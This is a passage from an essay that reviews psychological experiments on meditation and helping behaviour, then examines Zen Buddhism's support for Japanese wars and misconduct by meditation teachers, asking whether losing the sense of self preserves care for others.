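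People who care less about their own future might give more to others. Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols tested this in *Selfless Giving* (2013), four studies that measured or altered how much people expected their beliefs, values and goals to change. People who expected to change more gave more away. Three of the studies used real donations to charity, and the other used hypothetical choices about sharing with loved ones. Nichols later led the survey of Tibetan monastics, in which he and his colleagues expected the same pattern but found the opposite.

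In *Short Horizons and Tempting Situations* (2012), Hal Hershfield, Taya Cohen and Leigh Thompson found that people who felt less continuity with their future selves were more tolerant of unethical business decisions. They were also more likely to lie, make false promises and cheat, even after the researchers allowed for differences in personality and self-control. In the last study, people prompted to think about their future selves disapproved of unethical behaviour more than people who thought about the future in general.

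Caring less about one's future self could explain both the donations and the cheating. Giving money away leaves a person's future self poorer, and cheating exposes that self to being caught or feeling ashamed, so someone who cares less about it has less reason to avoid either. Neither result requires a change in how much people care about others. The monk who asked the Buddha what self his deeds would touch was worried about the same thing, since fear of consequences restrains people only if they care about whoever will suffer them.

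A formula that psychologists use for both patience and generosity shows how the two could come apart. Le Houcq Corbi, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes*, applied it to choices about waiting for money and choices about sharing it:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × distance)

For delayed money, distance is the number of days until it arrives. For shared money, it is how distant the other person is, from 0 for oneself to 100 for a stranger in the street. Each person has one *k* for delay and another for social distance, and a higher *k* means value falls faster as distance grows.

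Suppose someone can choose between receiving €10 in 360 days and letting a stranger have €10 today. If their *k* for delay is 0.01, their own €10 is worth 10 ÷ 4.6, or about €2.17, to them now. If their *k* for social distance is 0.05, the stranger's €10 is worth 10 ÷ 6, or about €1.67, to them, so they keep the money. If they then read that they will soon be a very different person, and their *k* for delay rises to 0.03, the value of their own €10 falls to about €0.85. They now give the money away, although they care as much about the stranger as before. To find out which *k* has changed, researchers have to give people choices that involve delay and choices that involve social distance.

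These experiments also change a different belief from the one Buddhists reject. Someone can expect their tastes and ambitions to change completely and still think that a single lasting self will have them all. The effect of reading a paragraph probably also wears off quickly. The monastics had studied no-self for years and reported almost no connection to their future selves, yet most of them kept the medicine. If the effect in *Selfless Giving* simply grew stronger as people felt less connected, the monastics should have been the most generous group in the survey.

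### A seat for someone on crutches

The best-known experiment on meditation and helping measured what people did when they thought the test hadn't begun. Paul Condon and colleagues offered people an eight-week course in either mindfulness or compassion meditation and put others on a waiting list (*Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering*, 2013). Mindfulness meditation trains people to notice the present without judging it. Afterwards, each participant came to the laboratory and sat in a waiting area with three chairs, two of them occupied by actors. Then a woman on crutches came in, looked at the chairs, sighed and leaned against the wall, while the actors ignored her.

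Half of the meditators gave up their seats, compared with 16 per cent of people on the waiting list. The two kinds of meditation had about the same effect. The difference between meditators and the waiting list is large, but it comes from only 39 people. If three more people on the waiting list had given up their seats, their rate would have doubled.

Berry, Hoerr and colleagues (2020), in *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, combined 29 comparisons involving 3,100 people. On average, mindfulness training increased prosocial acts by 0.43 standard deviations. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, the average trained person was more helpful than about two thirds of untrained people. The training reliably increased compassionate helping, such as responding to a person in distress, but not generosity or practical help that wasn't a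 response to suffering.

That pattern fits the idea that people feel pity when they see suffering, without needing a theory of who is suffering. Someone who is less preoccupied may notice the crutches sooner. Śāntideva's argument should have broader effects, because it gives people as much reason to relieve suffering they only read about as suffering they can see.

### How far to trust the average

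Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reached a much less enthusiastic conclusion from randomised trials in healthy adults. They found 22 trials, 16 of which reported enough detail to combine. The average effect in those 16 was a correlation of 0.26, or roughly half a standard deviation, which is no smaller than the average Berry and colleagues found. But Kreplin and colleagues doubted that the trials had measured the effect properly, and rated none as strong and 61 per cent as weak.

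Kreplin and colleagues found that meditation increased compassion and empathy but not connectedness, and did not reduce aggression or prejudice. Berry and colleagues, however, found reliable reductions in prejudice and retaliation. Kreplin and colleagues also compared the compassion trials by who taught the meditators and what the comparison group did.

| Trials measuring compassion | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
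|---|---|---|
| Comparison group waited | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.79 |
| Comparison group had another activity | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| An author of the study taught the course | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.57 |
| Someone else, or a recording, taught it | 0.26 | −0.07 to 0.59 |

Kreplin and colleagues overstated their findings when they reported that compassion increased only when the comparison group waited and only when an author taught the course. The average effect was nearly the same whether the comparison group waited or did another activity. The result for trials with another activity was not statistically significant because its confidence interval was wider, possibly just because there were fewer such trials or their results varied more. The difference between teachers was larger, but it was not statistically significant either. An enthusiastic author may teach better than a recording, or may unintentionally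 let participants know how they are expected to change.

Condon's experiment had both features that worried Kreplin and colleagues: the comparison group was on a waiting list, and Willa Miller, a co-author, taught the meditators. Daniel Lim, Condon and David DeSteno repeated the experiment in 2015 without either feature. For three weeks, participants used a smartphone app that taught mindfulness or one that trained mental skills such as memory. This time 37 per cent of the meditators gave up their seat, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The sample was again small and the team largely the same, but the meditation lessons were recorded, so no teacher could favour participants they hoped would do well.

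A more serious problem for anyone interested in care for others is that, according to Kreplin and colleagues, many of the trials measured compassion mainly with a questionnaire on *self*-compassion, meaning how kindly people treat themselves when things go wrong. Someone could score much higher after eight weeks without having thought about another person. Participants had also often repeated phrases about love and kindness towards themselves during the courses, so a higher score might show little more than that they remembered the phrases.

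Researchers also had some freedom in deciding what counted as a success. Kreplin and colleagues cite a trial report in which the researchers called a result with a p value of 0.069 marginally significant when it favoured meditation. On the next page, they called a different result with the same p value not significant, because that suited their hypothesis better.

### Training attention, compassion and perspective

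The ReSource project in Germany tested which part of meditation training makes people more altruistic. It enrolled 332 adults who were new to meditation, including 90 in comparison groups. The training had three modules, each with a three-day retreat followed by thirteen weeks of daily practice and weekly meetings. The Presence module trained attention to the breath and body. The Affect module trained compassion and gratitude. The Perspective module trained people to observe their own thoughts and take different viewpoints, for example by describing a recent event from the standpoint of one part of their personality.

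Two groups took all three modules, starting with Presence and then taking Affect and Perspective in opposite orders. A third group took only Affect. Anne Böckler and colleagues (2018) measured altruism with questionnaires, donations, games involving money, and a computer game in which players could help each other. Furnell and colleagues report that Affect increased altruistic behaviour, but Presence and Perspective did not significantly increase it. In a second paper on the same people, Affect also did most to increase their sense of a common humanity.

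The Perspective module was the closest to insight into no-self, because it asked people to see their personality as a collection of parts. It had no clear effect on altruism, which supports the suspicion that monks are kind because they have trained in compassion. But describing an argument with one's sister from the viewpoint of one's "inner judge" is very different from losing the sense that anyone owns the anger. People could finish the module seeing their personality as complicated and still feel that it belonged to them.

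Other experiments have added Buddhist ideas to short mindfulness courses. Siyin Chen and Christian Jordan (2020) gave 621 students ten minutes of recorded exercises a day for six days. One group practised ordinary mindfulness, and a second practised mindfulness with reflections on doing no harm and on how all beings depend on each other. A third did analytical thinking exercises, which the researchers also presented as mindfulness so that everyone would expect the same benefits. All the students then read about a mother struggling with homelessness and could donate their payment of 15 Canadian dollars to a housing charity.

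The students who had reflected on harm and interdependence were more likely to donate, and gave more, than those who had practised ordinary mindfulness. Ordinary mindfulness led to smaller donations than analytical thinking did. Furnell and colleagues suggest that a feeling of interdependence explains the larger donations, because the groups didn't differ in how much they said they wanted to contribute to other people's well-being. But the same recordings also included instructions not to cause harm. After a week of ethical reflection, some students may have donated because they could tell that they were expected to.

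The same reviewers ran a trial designed to separate ethical instruction from ideas about the self. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Ethics- Versus Wisdom-Based Mindfulness Practices*, Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2024) assigned 41 students at a British university in China to one of two eight-week courses. The courses were the same for the first five weeks. In the last three, one group continued with compassion, joy in other people's happiness and equanimity, while the other turned to impermanence, attachment and interdependence, including contemplation of no-self.

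The researchers measured volunteering by counting the charity links students clicked during the shared part of the course and the petitions they signed during the last part. The group that studied interdependence signed more petitions, after adjusting for earlier clicks. Students could also keep a ticket in a raffle for 1,000 yuan or donate it to the World Food Programme. Those on either course were more likely to donate it than a comparison group who took neither, but the two courses did not differ significantly. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, while donating the ticket means giving up a chance to win money. Many of the petitions were also about the environment and social justice, which a lesson on interdependence might well bring to mind.

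The trial's explanation for its result is also weak. Furnell and colleagues suggest that getting beyond an individualistic sense of self matters more than becoming more attentive or moral. But they measured how connected students felt to other people, which someone with an ordinary sense of self can also feel. Answers to the six questions about connectedness were not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.52 out of 1. Connectedness also fell in the compassion group, so the gap between the courses did not come only from the other group's gain. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.79 among 21 people with a p value of 0.59, and those figures can't both be right.

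The first author taught both courses. Students rated the teaching about equally in each, which is reassuring, but they might not have noticed if he was slightly more interested in one. Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2025), in *The Moderating Role of Personality*, found that courses with both ethical instruction and ideas about the self produced larger prosocial gains in people high in neuroticism, who worry and become upset easily. Perhaps these people had more self-concern to lose, or eight weeks of company and calm relieved them more.

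An experiment by Marine Bayot and colleagues (2020) compared a standard mindfulness course with one that added ethics, interdependence and a session on the self. According to Furnell and colleagues' review, people who took the expanded course reported more empathy, but only those who took the standard course became more prosocial in a computer game about throwing a ball to other players, some of whom might be left out. The results so far don't show that teaching people about the self makes them more helpful than teaching them to pay attention.

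### Less guilt, fewer amends

Meditation can also make people less helpful. In *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021), Michael Poulin and colleagues tested whether its effect depends on how people think of themselves. People with an independent view of the self think of themselves mainly as separate individuals, while people with an interdependent view think of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships. In the first study, with 366 people, a short mindfulness exercise made those with an interdependent view more helpful and those with an independent view less helpful.

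In the second study, the researchers changed how people saw themselves by having 325 participants circle the pronouns in a story about a trip to the city, told with either "I" or "we". Everyone then followed a fifteen-minute recording and could sign up for a time to help raise money for a charity. Mindfulness raised the odds of volunteering by 40 per cent among those who had read the "we" story and lowered them by 33 per cent among those who had read the "I" story. If half would have volunteered without mindfulness, those changes would move the figure to about 58 per cent and 40 per cent respectively.

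Furnell and colleagues include this study among their twelve as a test of contemplating interdependence. But circling "we" in a paragraph is not much like contemplation, and the result seems to reflect a more general effect. Mindfulness may strengthen whichever goals a person already has in mind. That would make it a poor source of new concern for others, but it would help explain why monks, who are taught from the start to practise for the sake of all beings, say it makes them kinder.

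Research on guilt shows more directly how losing a feeling about oneself could affect other people. *How to create a mindful community of practice*, a study of group meditation over Zoom, cites work by Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues suggesting that mindfulness can reduce guilt and the motivation to make amends. Their paper *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation* (2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. In one, people thought about someone they had wronged, then either focused on their breathing or let their minds wander. When they divided an imaginary $100 between that person, a charity and themselves, those who had focused on their breathing gave the person they had wronged less than the others did.

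Guilt is self-regarding in one sense, since it requires the thought that *I* did this, but it also benefits the injured person by prompting an apology. Someone who has stopped identifying with their past might see a cruel remark they made as just another event, regret the pain it caused, and never think to apologise. Hafenbrack's volunteers had not lost their sense of self, however, and breathing exercises may have reduced their guilt simply by calming them. Loving-kindness meditation led to more amends than focusing on the breath did, because it directed people's attention to others.

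Yoga and meditation may even strengthen the self they are supposed to weaken. In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018), Jochen Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for fifteen weeks and 162 meditators for four. Participants reported higher self-esteem soon after practising than when they had not just practised, and were more inclined to think themselves better than the average participant. Gebauer and colleagues explain that people come to see any skill they practise as an important part of who they are and want to be good at it, so a meditator can become proud of having very little ego.

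Le Houcq Corbi and colleagues addressed several weaknesses that Kreplin and colleagues had criticised. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and advertised the study as being about health, without mentioning meditation. They gave 82 people a 31-day online course, either in mindfulness or in topics such as sleep and diet. The mindfulness course included three days of loving-kindness and a day on the question "Who am I?". Before and after the course, participants chose between money for themselves and reductions in carbon emissions. These choices were real, because the researchers paid out the money or bought emission permits and destroyed them.

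The odds of choosing the emission cut fell by more than half among the meditators and hardly changed in the health group, although the researchers had expected mindfulness to make people more environmentally friendly. Neither donations to environmental charities nor people's stated attitudes changed.

Participants also chose between keeping €5 to €10 for themselves and taking €5 while another person, from their mother to a stranger, got €5 too. Mindfulness made no difference to these choices, or to either *k*. The meditators did become quicker to choose selfishly than to share, and an exploratory model of their decisions suggested a slight initial lean towards the selfish option. But the comparison of decision times with the health group just missed significance, and the lean didn't change what the meditators chose. The study is better evidence that a month of mindfulness doesn't increase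 generosity than that it makes people selfish.

### The step nobody measured

These experiments can show whether care survives the loss of the self only if they establish that some participants lost it. The usual reasoning is that meditation weakens the sense of self, and that a weaker sense of self makes people help more. Psychologists would call the weaker sense of self a mediator. Most of the studies don't measure it. They measure only meditation and helping, or add a measure of something related, such as attention, empathy or a feeling of connection.

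Short courses probably rarely get people to that middle step. Millière and colleagues note that meditation seems to dramatically disrupt self-consciousness mostly in highly experienced meditators. Even among the meditators whom Nave and colleagues trained specifically to dissolve their boundaries, only a few managed it completely. The students with the smartphone app had practised for just three weeks, so those who gave up their chair for the woman on crutches almost certainly still had an ordinary sense of self.

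Researchers also can't assume that a small change in the sense of self shows what a large one would do. Millière and colleagues suggest that people may lose the self only after passing a critical point. If so, studying people who feel slightly less absorbed in their own story after eight weeks reveals little about people who have lost their sense of self. A small change might free up attention for others, but a large one might remove the feelings that make a person care about them.

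The only study of emptiness meditation in Furnell and colleagues' review, by William Van Gordon and colleagues (2019), recruited well-suited participants, 25 meditators with an average of 25 years' experience. Each did one session of emptiness meditation and, on another occasion, one of mindfulness. They filled in a short questionnaire about compassion for strangers within a day before and after each session. Their scores rose after both, but more after emptiness meditation. The larger rise may have come from meditating longer, because the emptiness sessions averaged 76 minutes, whereas participants were asked to practise mindfulness for at least 45. They also knew which practice their tradition considers more profound, and the study gave them no opportunity to help anyone.

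In a study by Jesús Montero-Marin and colleagues (2016), nineteen experienced meditators spent eight or nine hours a day on insight practice during a month-long silent retreat. Afterwards they scored higher on cooperativeness, which includes compassion and identification with others, and lower on reward dependence, a trait associated with needing other people's approval. The second change could be good or bad for others. Someone who doesn't need approval can be honest and generous without expecting thanks, but may also stop noticing that a friend is hurt.

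Newer research has not filled the gap. Lamas-Morales, García-Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Deconstructive Meditative Practices in Improving Mental Health and Well-being*, reviewed 18 studies of meditation that directly examines how the mind constructs a self, the kind most likely to produce the missing step. But the review is mainly about depression, anxiety, stress and well-being, with prosocial dispositions as a secondary outcome, and only a few of the studies randomly assigned participants.

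### An experiment that could close the gap

An experiment lasting an afternoon could answer part of the question. Some meditators can dissolve their sense of boundaries and restore it when asked, as a few of Nave's volunteers did. Researchers could have such people meditate in the laboratory. A computer would randomly assign each of them to end the session by dissolving their boundaries, feeling them clearly, or practising loving-kindness. On the way out, they would meet someone struggling with crutches or a spilled bag of shopping. An interviewer would ask what had happened to their sense of self only after this encounter, so that the questions couldn't prompt anyone to behave selflessly.

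Finding enough people would be difficult. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in helping from 25 to 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 150 people in each group. If only seven in 46 meditators can dissolve their boundaries completely, as in Nave's study, they would have to screen about 2,000 meditators to fill two groups. Testing each person several times would reduce that number, but participants become suspicious when the staged encounter with a stranger with shopping is repeated.

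Such a study would show whether a brief loss of self changes what people do immediately afterwards. A lasting loss requires a trial that runs for years. Researchers could assign beginners at random to one of four courses:

- meditation that examines the self, without instruction in compassion
- compassion meditation, without teaching about no-self
- both together, as Buddhist traditions usually teach them
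- a convincing imitation of meditation.

Kreplin and colleagues describe how the psychologist Smith made the last of these work. He wrote a 71-page manual on the benefits of a technique he had invented, and gave it to an assistant who didn't know it was a placebo. The assistant lectured on it with apparent conviction, and participants then sat in a dark room for twenty minutes twice a day, thinking about whatever they liked. In a new trial, the teachers of all four courses should likewise have no part in designing the study or analysing the results.

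The researchers would measure people's sense of self before the training and every few months afterwards, asking separately whether thoughts feel like their own, whether they seem to be the one who acts, and where they feel their boundaries are. A measure that doesn't rely on self-report, such as the brain's response to one's own face after a word about death, would help to show whether a change went beyond what people say. Partners, children and friends, who wouldn't know which course the person had taken, would report on forgotten birthdays, patience and affection.

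Participants should also face three kinds of choice, between money for themselves and help for a stranger, between help for a stranger and the emission cut, and between help for a stranger and help for their own mother or child. If they gave up more of their own money but cared no more about the stranger than about the emission cut, their self-interest would probably have weakened without their compassion growing. A person who began to treat their mother like a stranger would have become more impartial but lost their particular attachment to her.

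Random assignment would show the effects of each course but not of losing the sense of self, because the people who lose it would not be a random selection from their course. They might have practised longer or been unusually open to strange experiences from the start. The researchers would therefore also need to record which change came first. If a woman becomes more patient with her children in March and loses her sense of self in October, that loss can't have made her more patient. The most informative participants would be those who took the course without compassion training, lost their sense of self, and had families who could describe them before and after.

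Some volunteers might be harmed, as several of the people the Brown team interviewed were. To run a trial responsibly, researchers would have to exclude people at high risk, check on everyone regularly, and have clinicians ready to help anyone who became frightened or numb. They would also have to warn volunteers that they might stop feeling love for their families, and researchers don't know how likely that is. Many parents would sensibly decline, leaving the trial with fewer of the people whose attachments it would be most important to study.

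## The historical record: Buddhism in wartime and misconduct by teachers

Nobody has run that trial, but Buddhist communities have taught no-self for many centuries, often to people who meditated all their lives, and historians can study how those people behaved. Some of the teaching's most accomplished followers have blessed wars of conquest or mistreated their students, which would be surprising if accepting no-self reliably preserved care for others.

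### Emptiness and the sword

In the early seventeenth century Takuan Sōhō, a master of the Rinzai school of Zen, advised the swordsman Yagyū Munenori on how to fight. Victoria (2010), in *The “Negative Side” of D. T. Suzuki’s Relationship to War*, quotes a passage in which Takuan describes the raised sword, the man holding it and the man about to die as all "of emptiness", and compares striking the man down to lightning splitting the spring breeze. Pakudha Kaccāyana had also argued that a sword harms nobody, but his argument relied on an indestructible soul, while Takuan's did not require a soul.

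If the victim is empty, as Takuan argued, so are Yagyū's lord and the lord's orders, yet Takuan also wrote that a warrior must be completely loyal to his lord. He analysed the victim in ultimate terms but left the lord in conventional ones. Someone else could just as well do the reverse, and refuse to kill a man for the sake of an empty lord. Brian Victoria, a historian and a priest of Sōtō, another Zen school, makes the related argument that Takuan and later Zen leaders let ultimate truth override conventional truth, in which people still feel pain.

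Takuan's other advice to Yagyū was about "no-mind", a state in which someone acts without deliberating or watching themselves. Takuan wrote that a dancer who thinks about dancing well dances badly, and that a swordsman should likewise forget what he is doing and strike. This is sensible advice about skill, and a surgeon could use it too. Takuan also told warriors not to hate others, so a swordsman who followed all of this advice would kill skillfully and without anger, on someone else's orders.

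The idea was old by then. Victoria cites the French scholar Paul Demiéville on a seventh-century text from Chan, the Chinese tradition that became Zen in Japan. On Demiéville's reading, the text treats killing as evil only if the killer fails to see that the victim is empty and dreamlike. In the eighth century the Chinese writer Liang Su was already complaining that Chan teachers told ordinary people that good and evil had no significance, and that people liked hearing it.

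### Soldiers without selves

Victoria's book *Zen at War* (1997) collected statements by Japanese Buddhists who supported their country's wars between 1868 and 1945. One of them was Sugimoto Gorō, an army officer and long-time Zen practitioner who died in battle in northern China in 1937. In a posthumous book, Sugimoto wrote that Zen had let him get rid of his ego and so become one with the emperor. Publishers printed about 1.3 million copies, many for middle schools. His Zen master, Yamazaki Ekijū, judged that Sugimoto had completed his practice and was qualified to teach.

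In March 1937 Ishihara Toshiaki, a Sōtō leader, said that a person called on to die should enter a realm where "oneself" does not intrude even slightly. An army major, Ōkubo Kōichi, agreed enthusiastically and said that a soldier must become one with his superior, and even become the order he receives, so that he advances when told to.

If we take these men at their word, their concern for themselves had fallen, as Śāntideva's argument predicts, but their impartial care had not grown to match. As in the painkiller example, someone who stops giving their own pain extra weight may still give a stranger's pain very little. A soldier like that is more dangerous than a selfish one, because a selfish soldier wants to go home. The Japanese army would have wanted such soldiers even without Buddhism, since the emperor had told its men in 1882 to regard their lives as lighter than goose feathers.

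Ōkubo's soldier may also be more like a person whose self has expanded than one who has lost it. Sascha Fink suggests that this kind of expansion happens in many reports of ego dissolution. The soldier's self would have expanded only as far as the nation. Victoria calls this a "wego", the Buddhist scholar David Loy's word for a collective identity that divides inside from outside just as the personal ego does.

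Buddhists continued to use the language of compassion during the war. Hitane Jōzan, a Rinzai scholar-priest, described the invasion of China as a bodhisattva's practice that would help the Chinese "live as true Orientals". The historian John Dower estimates that at least ten million Chinese died in the war. Hitane might still have scored very high on a compassion questionnaire in those years.

### The dispute over D. T. Suzuki

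Much of the argument about *Zen at War* concerns D. T. Suzuki (1870–1966), who introduced Zen to a large Western readership. Victoria portrayed him as a supporter of Japanese militarism. Kemmyō Taira Satō, who worked under Suzuki in the last two years of Suzuki's life, checked the book's quotations against the Japanese originals. In *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War* (2008), he concluded that Victoria had often put his political concerns ahead of accuracy.

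Victoria and Satō disagree first about a chapter on religion and the state that Suzuki published in 1896, when he was 26. In it he wrote that a country might have to take up arms "in the name of religion" against an aggressor, and that soldiers who die doing their duty have no regrets. Victoria, following the Japanese scholar Ichikawa Hakugen, had linked the chapter to Japan's war against China in 1894–95. Satō replies that the chapter never mentions that war and defends only defensive fighting. The chapter also contains a long attack on governments that use the word "justice" to hide their self-interest. Victoria answers that governments call nearly all their wars defensive, so approving only defensive wars restrained nobody.

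Satō clearly has the stronger case on some points. Victoria argued that Suzuki was enthusiastic about Japan's military activities in Asia, citing a 1943 article in which Suzuki urged Buddhists to join an "ideological struggle" for East Asian culture. *Brian Victoria and the Question of Scholarship* (Satō and Kirchner, 2010) prints the next paragraph, where Suzuki explains that such a struggle does not mean pinning an opponent to the ground, and that the East should accept Western culture. In another passage Victoria quoted, the only explicit reference to the war in China is his own addition in square brackets. The poet Gary Snyder and the Zen teacher Nelson Foster, writing in Tricycle, found Satō's defence of Suzuki convincing.

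Victoria has other evidence that is harder to dismiss. In 1904 Suzuki greeted Japan's first naval victories over Russia as "a brilliant start". Victoria also found no public criticism by Suzuki, before the defeat in 1945, of any of Japan's wars, although Suzuki worried about the country's direction in his private letters. But by 2010 Victoria had accepted that Suzuki, unlike other Zen leaders, did not promote emperor worship or call the war holy.

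The two sides agree on points that matter more here than Suzuki's reputation. Satō and Kirchner accept Victoria's central claim that the Japanese Buddhist establishment helped make the army's atrocities possible. Both sides also accept Suzuki's 1938 statement that Zen is flexible enough to be "wedded to anarchism or fascism, communism or democracy". Satō explains that Suzuki meant Zen as meditation, which people can use for good or evil. Victoria thinks the statement is true of meditation as Zen has taught it, and concludes that such meditation isn't Buddhist. He cites a discourse in which Ānanda says that the Buddha did not praise some kinds of meditation, including the kind practised by someone absorbed in ill will. So Satō and Victoria both think that a person can master Zen meditation without acquiring any particular values from it.

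Several Zen institutions later apologised. According to a press report on thezensite, Myōshin-ji, the head temple of a Rinzai branch, expressed regret for giving invasion and colonisation a religious purpose and admitted that its members had raised money for military aircraft. The Tenryū-ji temple and the Sanbō Kyōdan foundation also apologised, after a Mrs. Buitendijk wrote to them. Victoria (2013), in *Zen as a Cult of Death*, presents the apologies as a response to his books. These institutions taught no-self throughout, and evidently found it compatible with supporting the war and with regretting it half a century later. They changed their position only after outsiders prompted them.

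### Refusal and relief

A few Japanese Buddhists had resisted. Uchiyama Gudō, a Sōtō priest, spoke out against the war with Russia in 1904–05. In a 1909 pamphlet for poor tenant farmers, he wrote that the emperor was not a god and that the farmers' poverty was not a punishment for bad deeds in past lives. The government hanged him and ten other activists on 24 January 1911. The prison chaplain later said that Uchiyama's calm had moved him so much that he bowed as Uchiyama passed. According to ahorbinski's *Book review*, a blog review of *Zen at War*, the leaders of all the Buddhist sects had condemned Uchiyama. There were few Buddhist pacifists, according to Tricycle's review of the book.

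Better-known examples come from India and Vietnam. Baran Strategies' *Zen Holy War?* cites the Indian king Aśoka, who cut back his military campaigns after he converted to Buddhism, and the Vietnamese monks who burned themselves to death in protest. The first, Thích Quảng Đức, did so in Saigon in June 1963 over the government's treatment of Buddhists; others protested against the war itself. The movement now called engaged Buddhism, which applies Buddhist practice to social problems, is usually said to have begun in this period (Victoria and Miyata, 2023, *Engaged Buddhism*). One of its founders, the monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, helped set up a school whose young volunteers rebuilt bombed villages.

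Nhất Hạnh taught that nobody has a separate self. The speaker of one of his poems is both a twelve-year-old refugee who drowns herself after a pirate rapes her and the pirate himself. Nhất Hạnh used emptiness to make readers feel the girl's suffering as their own, while Takuan had used it to deny that there was a victim. Neither conclusion follows from the absence of a separate self alone. Nhất Hạnh's has a stronger claim to being traditional, since Mahāyāna Buddhists had paired emptiness with compassion from early on. But because he inherited that pairing, we can't tell from his relief work what effect a belief in emptiness would have had without the teaching of compassion.

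The monks who burned themselves are also difficult evidence because their willingness to die resembles that of Ishihara's ideal soldier. Unlike him, they killed nobody else, probably more because of their vows against killing than because they valued their own lives so little.

### Teachers credited with insight

In wartime a government can hang dissenters, so people's silence, or even their enthusiasm, is weak evidence of what they care about. Teachers in modern Western countries have had much more freedom. Many of them had also meditated for decades, unlike most of the monastics in the Tibetan survey, and their traditions had recognised them as people of deep insight.

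The Slate Star Codex post *Is Enlightenment Compatible With Sex Scandals?* (2019) cites The Atlantic's count that three of the four founders of American Zen caused major public sex scandals, as did the fourth founder's successor. Teachers in Tibetan traditions have also faced grave accusations. Tricycle reports that in July 2017, eight long-time students of Sogyal Rinpoche, the author of a bestselling book on death, accused him of decades of sexual, physical and psychological abuse. His organisation, Rigpa, announced that he would go into retreat. A lawyer Rigpa hired to investigate concluded in 2018 that Sogyal had seriously abused some of his students.

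A Harvard case study by Pierce (2025) quotes a public letter from the Sakyong, the head of the Shambhala community, who had had relationships with women there. He apologised and wrote that he had "recently learned" that some of these women felt harmed. If that is accurate, he had missed something obvious to the people closest to it, as Martin's grieving doctor had.

The case of John Yates is less clear. Yates, a neuroscientist also known as Culadasa, wrote a popular meditation manual, *The Mind Illuminated*, and directed the Dharma Treasure community in Arizona. Taft, introducing him on a podcast, said he had practised Buddhist meditation for over four decades. On 19 August 2019 the community's board announced that it had removed him from all his positions. Engage!'s *Culadasa Accused of Sexual Misconduct* reprints the board's letter, which five board members signed, including his wife. The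 board accused Yates of adultery over four years with multiple women, some of them sex workers, and said this had led to extended relationships with about ten women. It alleged that he gave some of the women significant financial support, partly without his wife's knowledge or consent. According to the board, he admitted the adultery and said he had answered his wife's questions with a mixture of admissions, partial truths and lies. The board had no evidence of unwanted advances or improper conduct with students.

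Four days later Yates apologised for adultery and "wrong speech", and said that the relationships had been consensual and that none of the women were his students. In January 2021 he released a 33-page account disputing the board's accusations. He discussed it in Guru Viking's interview *Denounced In The Dharma* (2021). According to its published outline, he now said that he and his wife had been separated, and the interviewer asked why he had first admitted to adultery. A separation would change how the relationships look but would not by itself answer the charge of lying.

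It would be useful to know whether Yates thought losing a sense of self had contributed to any of this. The outline's segment on "psychological blindspots and spiritual plateaus" suggests he thought his practice had left some problems untouched, but it doesn't connect these to a loss of self. A philosophical paper on trauma, *A Mindful Bypassing*, argues that the doctrine of no-self may encourage people to overlook psychological injuries in their pursuit of liberation. Someone who did that would behave badly because of an old problem they had never examined, and their care for others need not have changed.

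An experienced practitioner who claims to be enlightened gave Slate Star Codex a more worrying explanation. He said people in his tradition accept that meditation dissolves social conditioning. Compassion is supposed to emerge in its place, but sometimes it doesn't, and the person is left without values. This does little harm in a monastery, where a meditator has few temptations. If he is right, some of what looks like kindness in ordinary people is conditioning that depends on the sense of self, perhaps on shame and guilt, and it can disappear before anything replaces it. Hafenbrack's experiments on guilt offer some support for this. But this is one man's theory about people he may not know, and applying it to Yates would be guesswork.

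Teachers can also use the doctrine to protect each other. *Buddhist Teachers' Responses to Sexual Violence* (Buckner, 2020) examines how colleagues responded when women accused the American teacher Noah Levine of sexual misconduct, which he denied. In a talk, one colleague, Josh Korda, recommended an open mind and warned against sorting people into "guilty" and "innocent". Buckner argues that such talk appears neutral but treats believing the women as a failure of practice. Korda objected equally to people who called the affair a witch hunt. Many people with no interest in Buddhism would also wait for an investigation, but Buddhism provided a way to present waiting as wise.

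### How much the cases prove

Lists of scandals leave out everyone who has had the same insight and lived quietly. Suppose a thousand people in a country have lastingly lost the sense of self, twenty of them become famous teachers, and ten of those twenty are involved in scandals. The overall rate of misconduct would be 1 per cent if none of the other 980 had behaved badly, and 50 per cent if 490 of them had. Nobody knows the real figures. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's post compared the scandals to a list of murderous cardiologists, which anyone could compile because there are so many cardiologists. Another replied that there are far fewer recognised Buddhist masters than cardiologists, so the scandals are more like finding that over half of the twenty most respected cardiologists had murdered someone. The reply is a fair answer to the charge of picking cases, but the masters on such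 a list are still few, and all of them are famous.

Fame and authority, rather than meditation, could explain the scandals, since powerful men who believe in souls also exploit people who admire them. Tricycle's Andrew Cooper observed that scandals thrive where a community cuts itself off from others, and a Tibetan Buddhist teacher, Lama Palden, compared each centre to "its own little kingdom". To blame or credit the loss of self, one would have to show that these teachers behaved worse or better than equally powerful clergy of other religions.

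The war record has the same gap. Wise Attention (2014) points out that churches on both sides supported the First World War. According to ahorbinski, Japanese Christians were also fervently patriotic, and during the 1894–95 war with China they visited wounded soldiers in hospital while the public criticised Buddhists for doing too little. Satō extends the blame for later wars to the Pure Land and Nichiren schools, though neither was known for training swordsmen. Victoria believes that Zen did more than support the nation, because officers used its teachings to train troops. He may be right that Zen made them better soldiers, but it is much less likely that a belief in souls among its monks would have kept Japan out of China.

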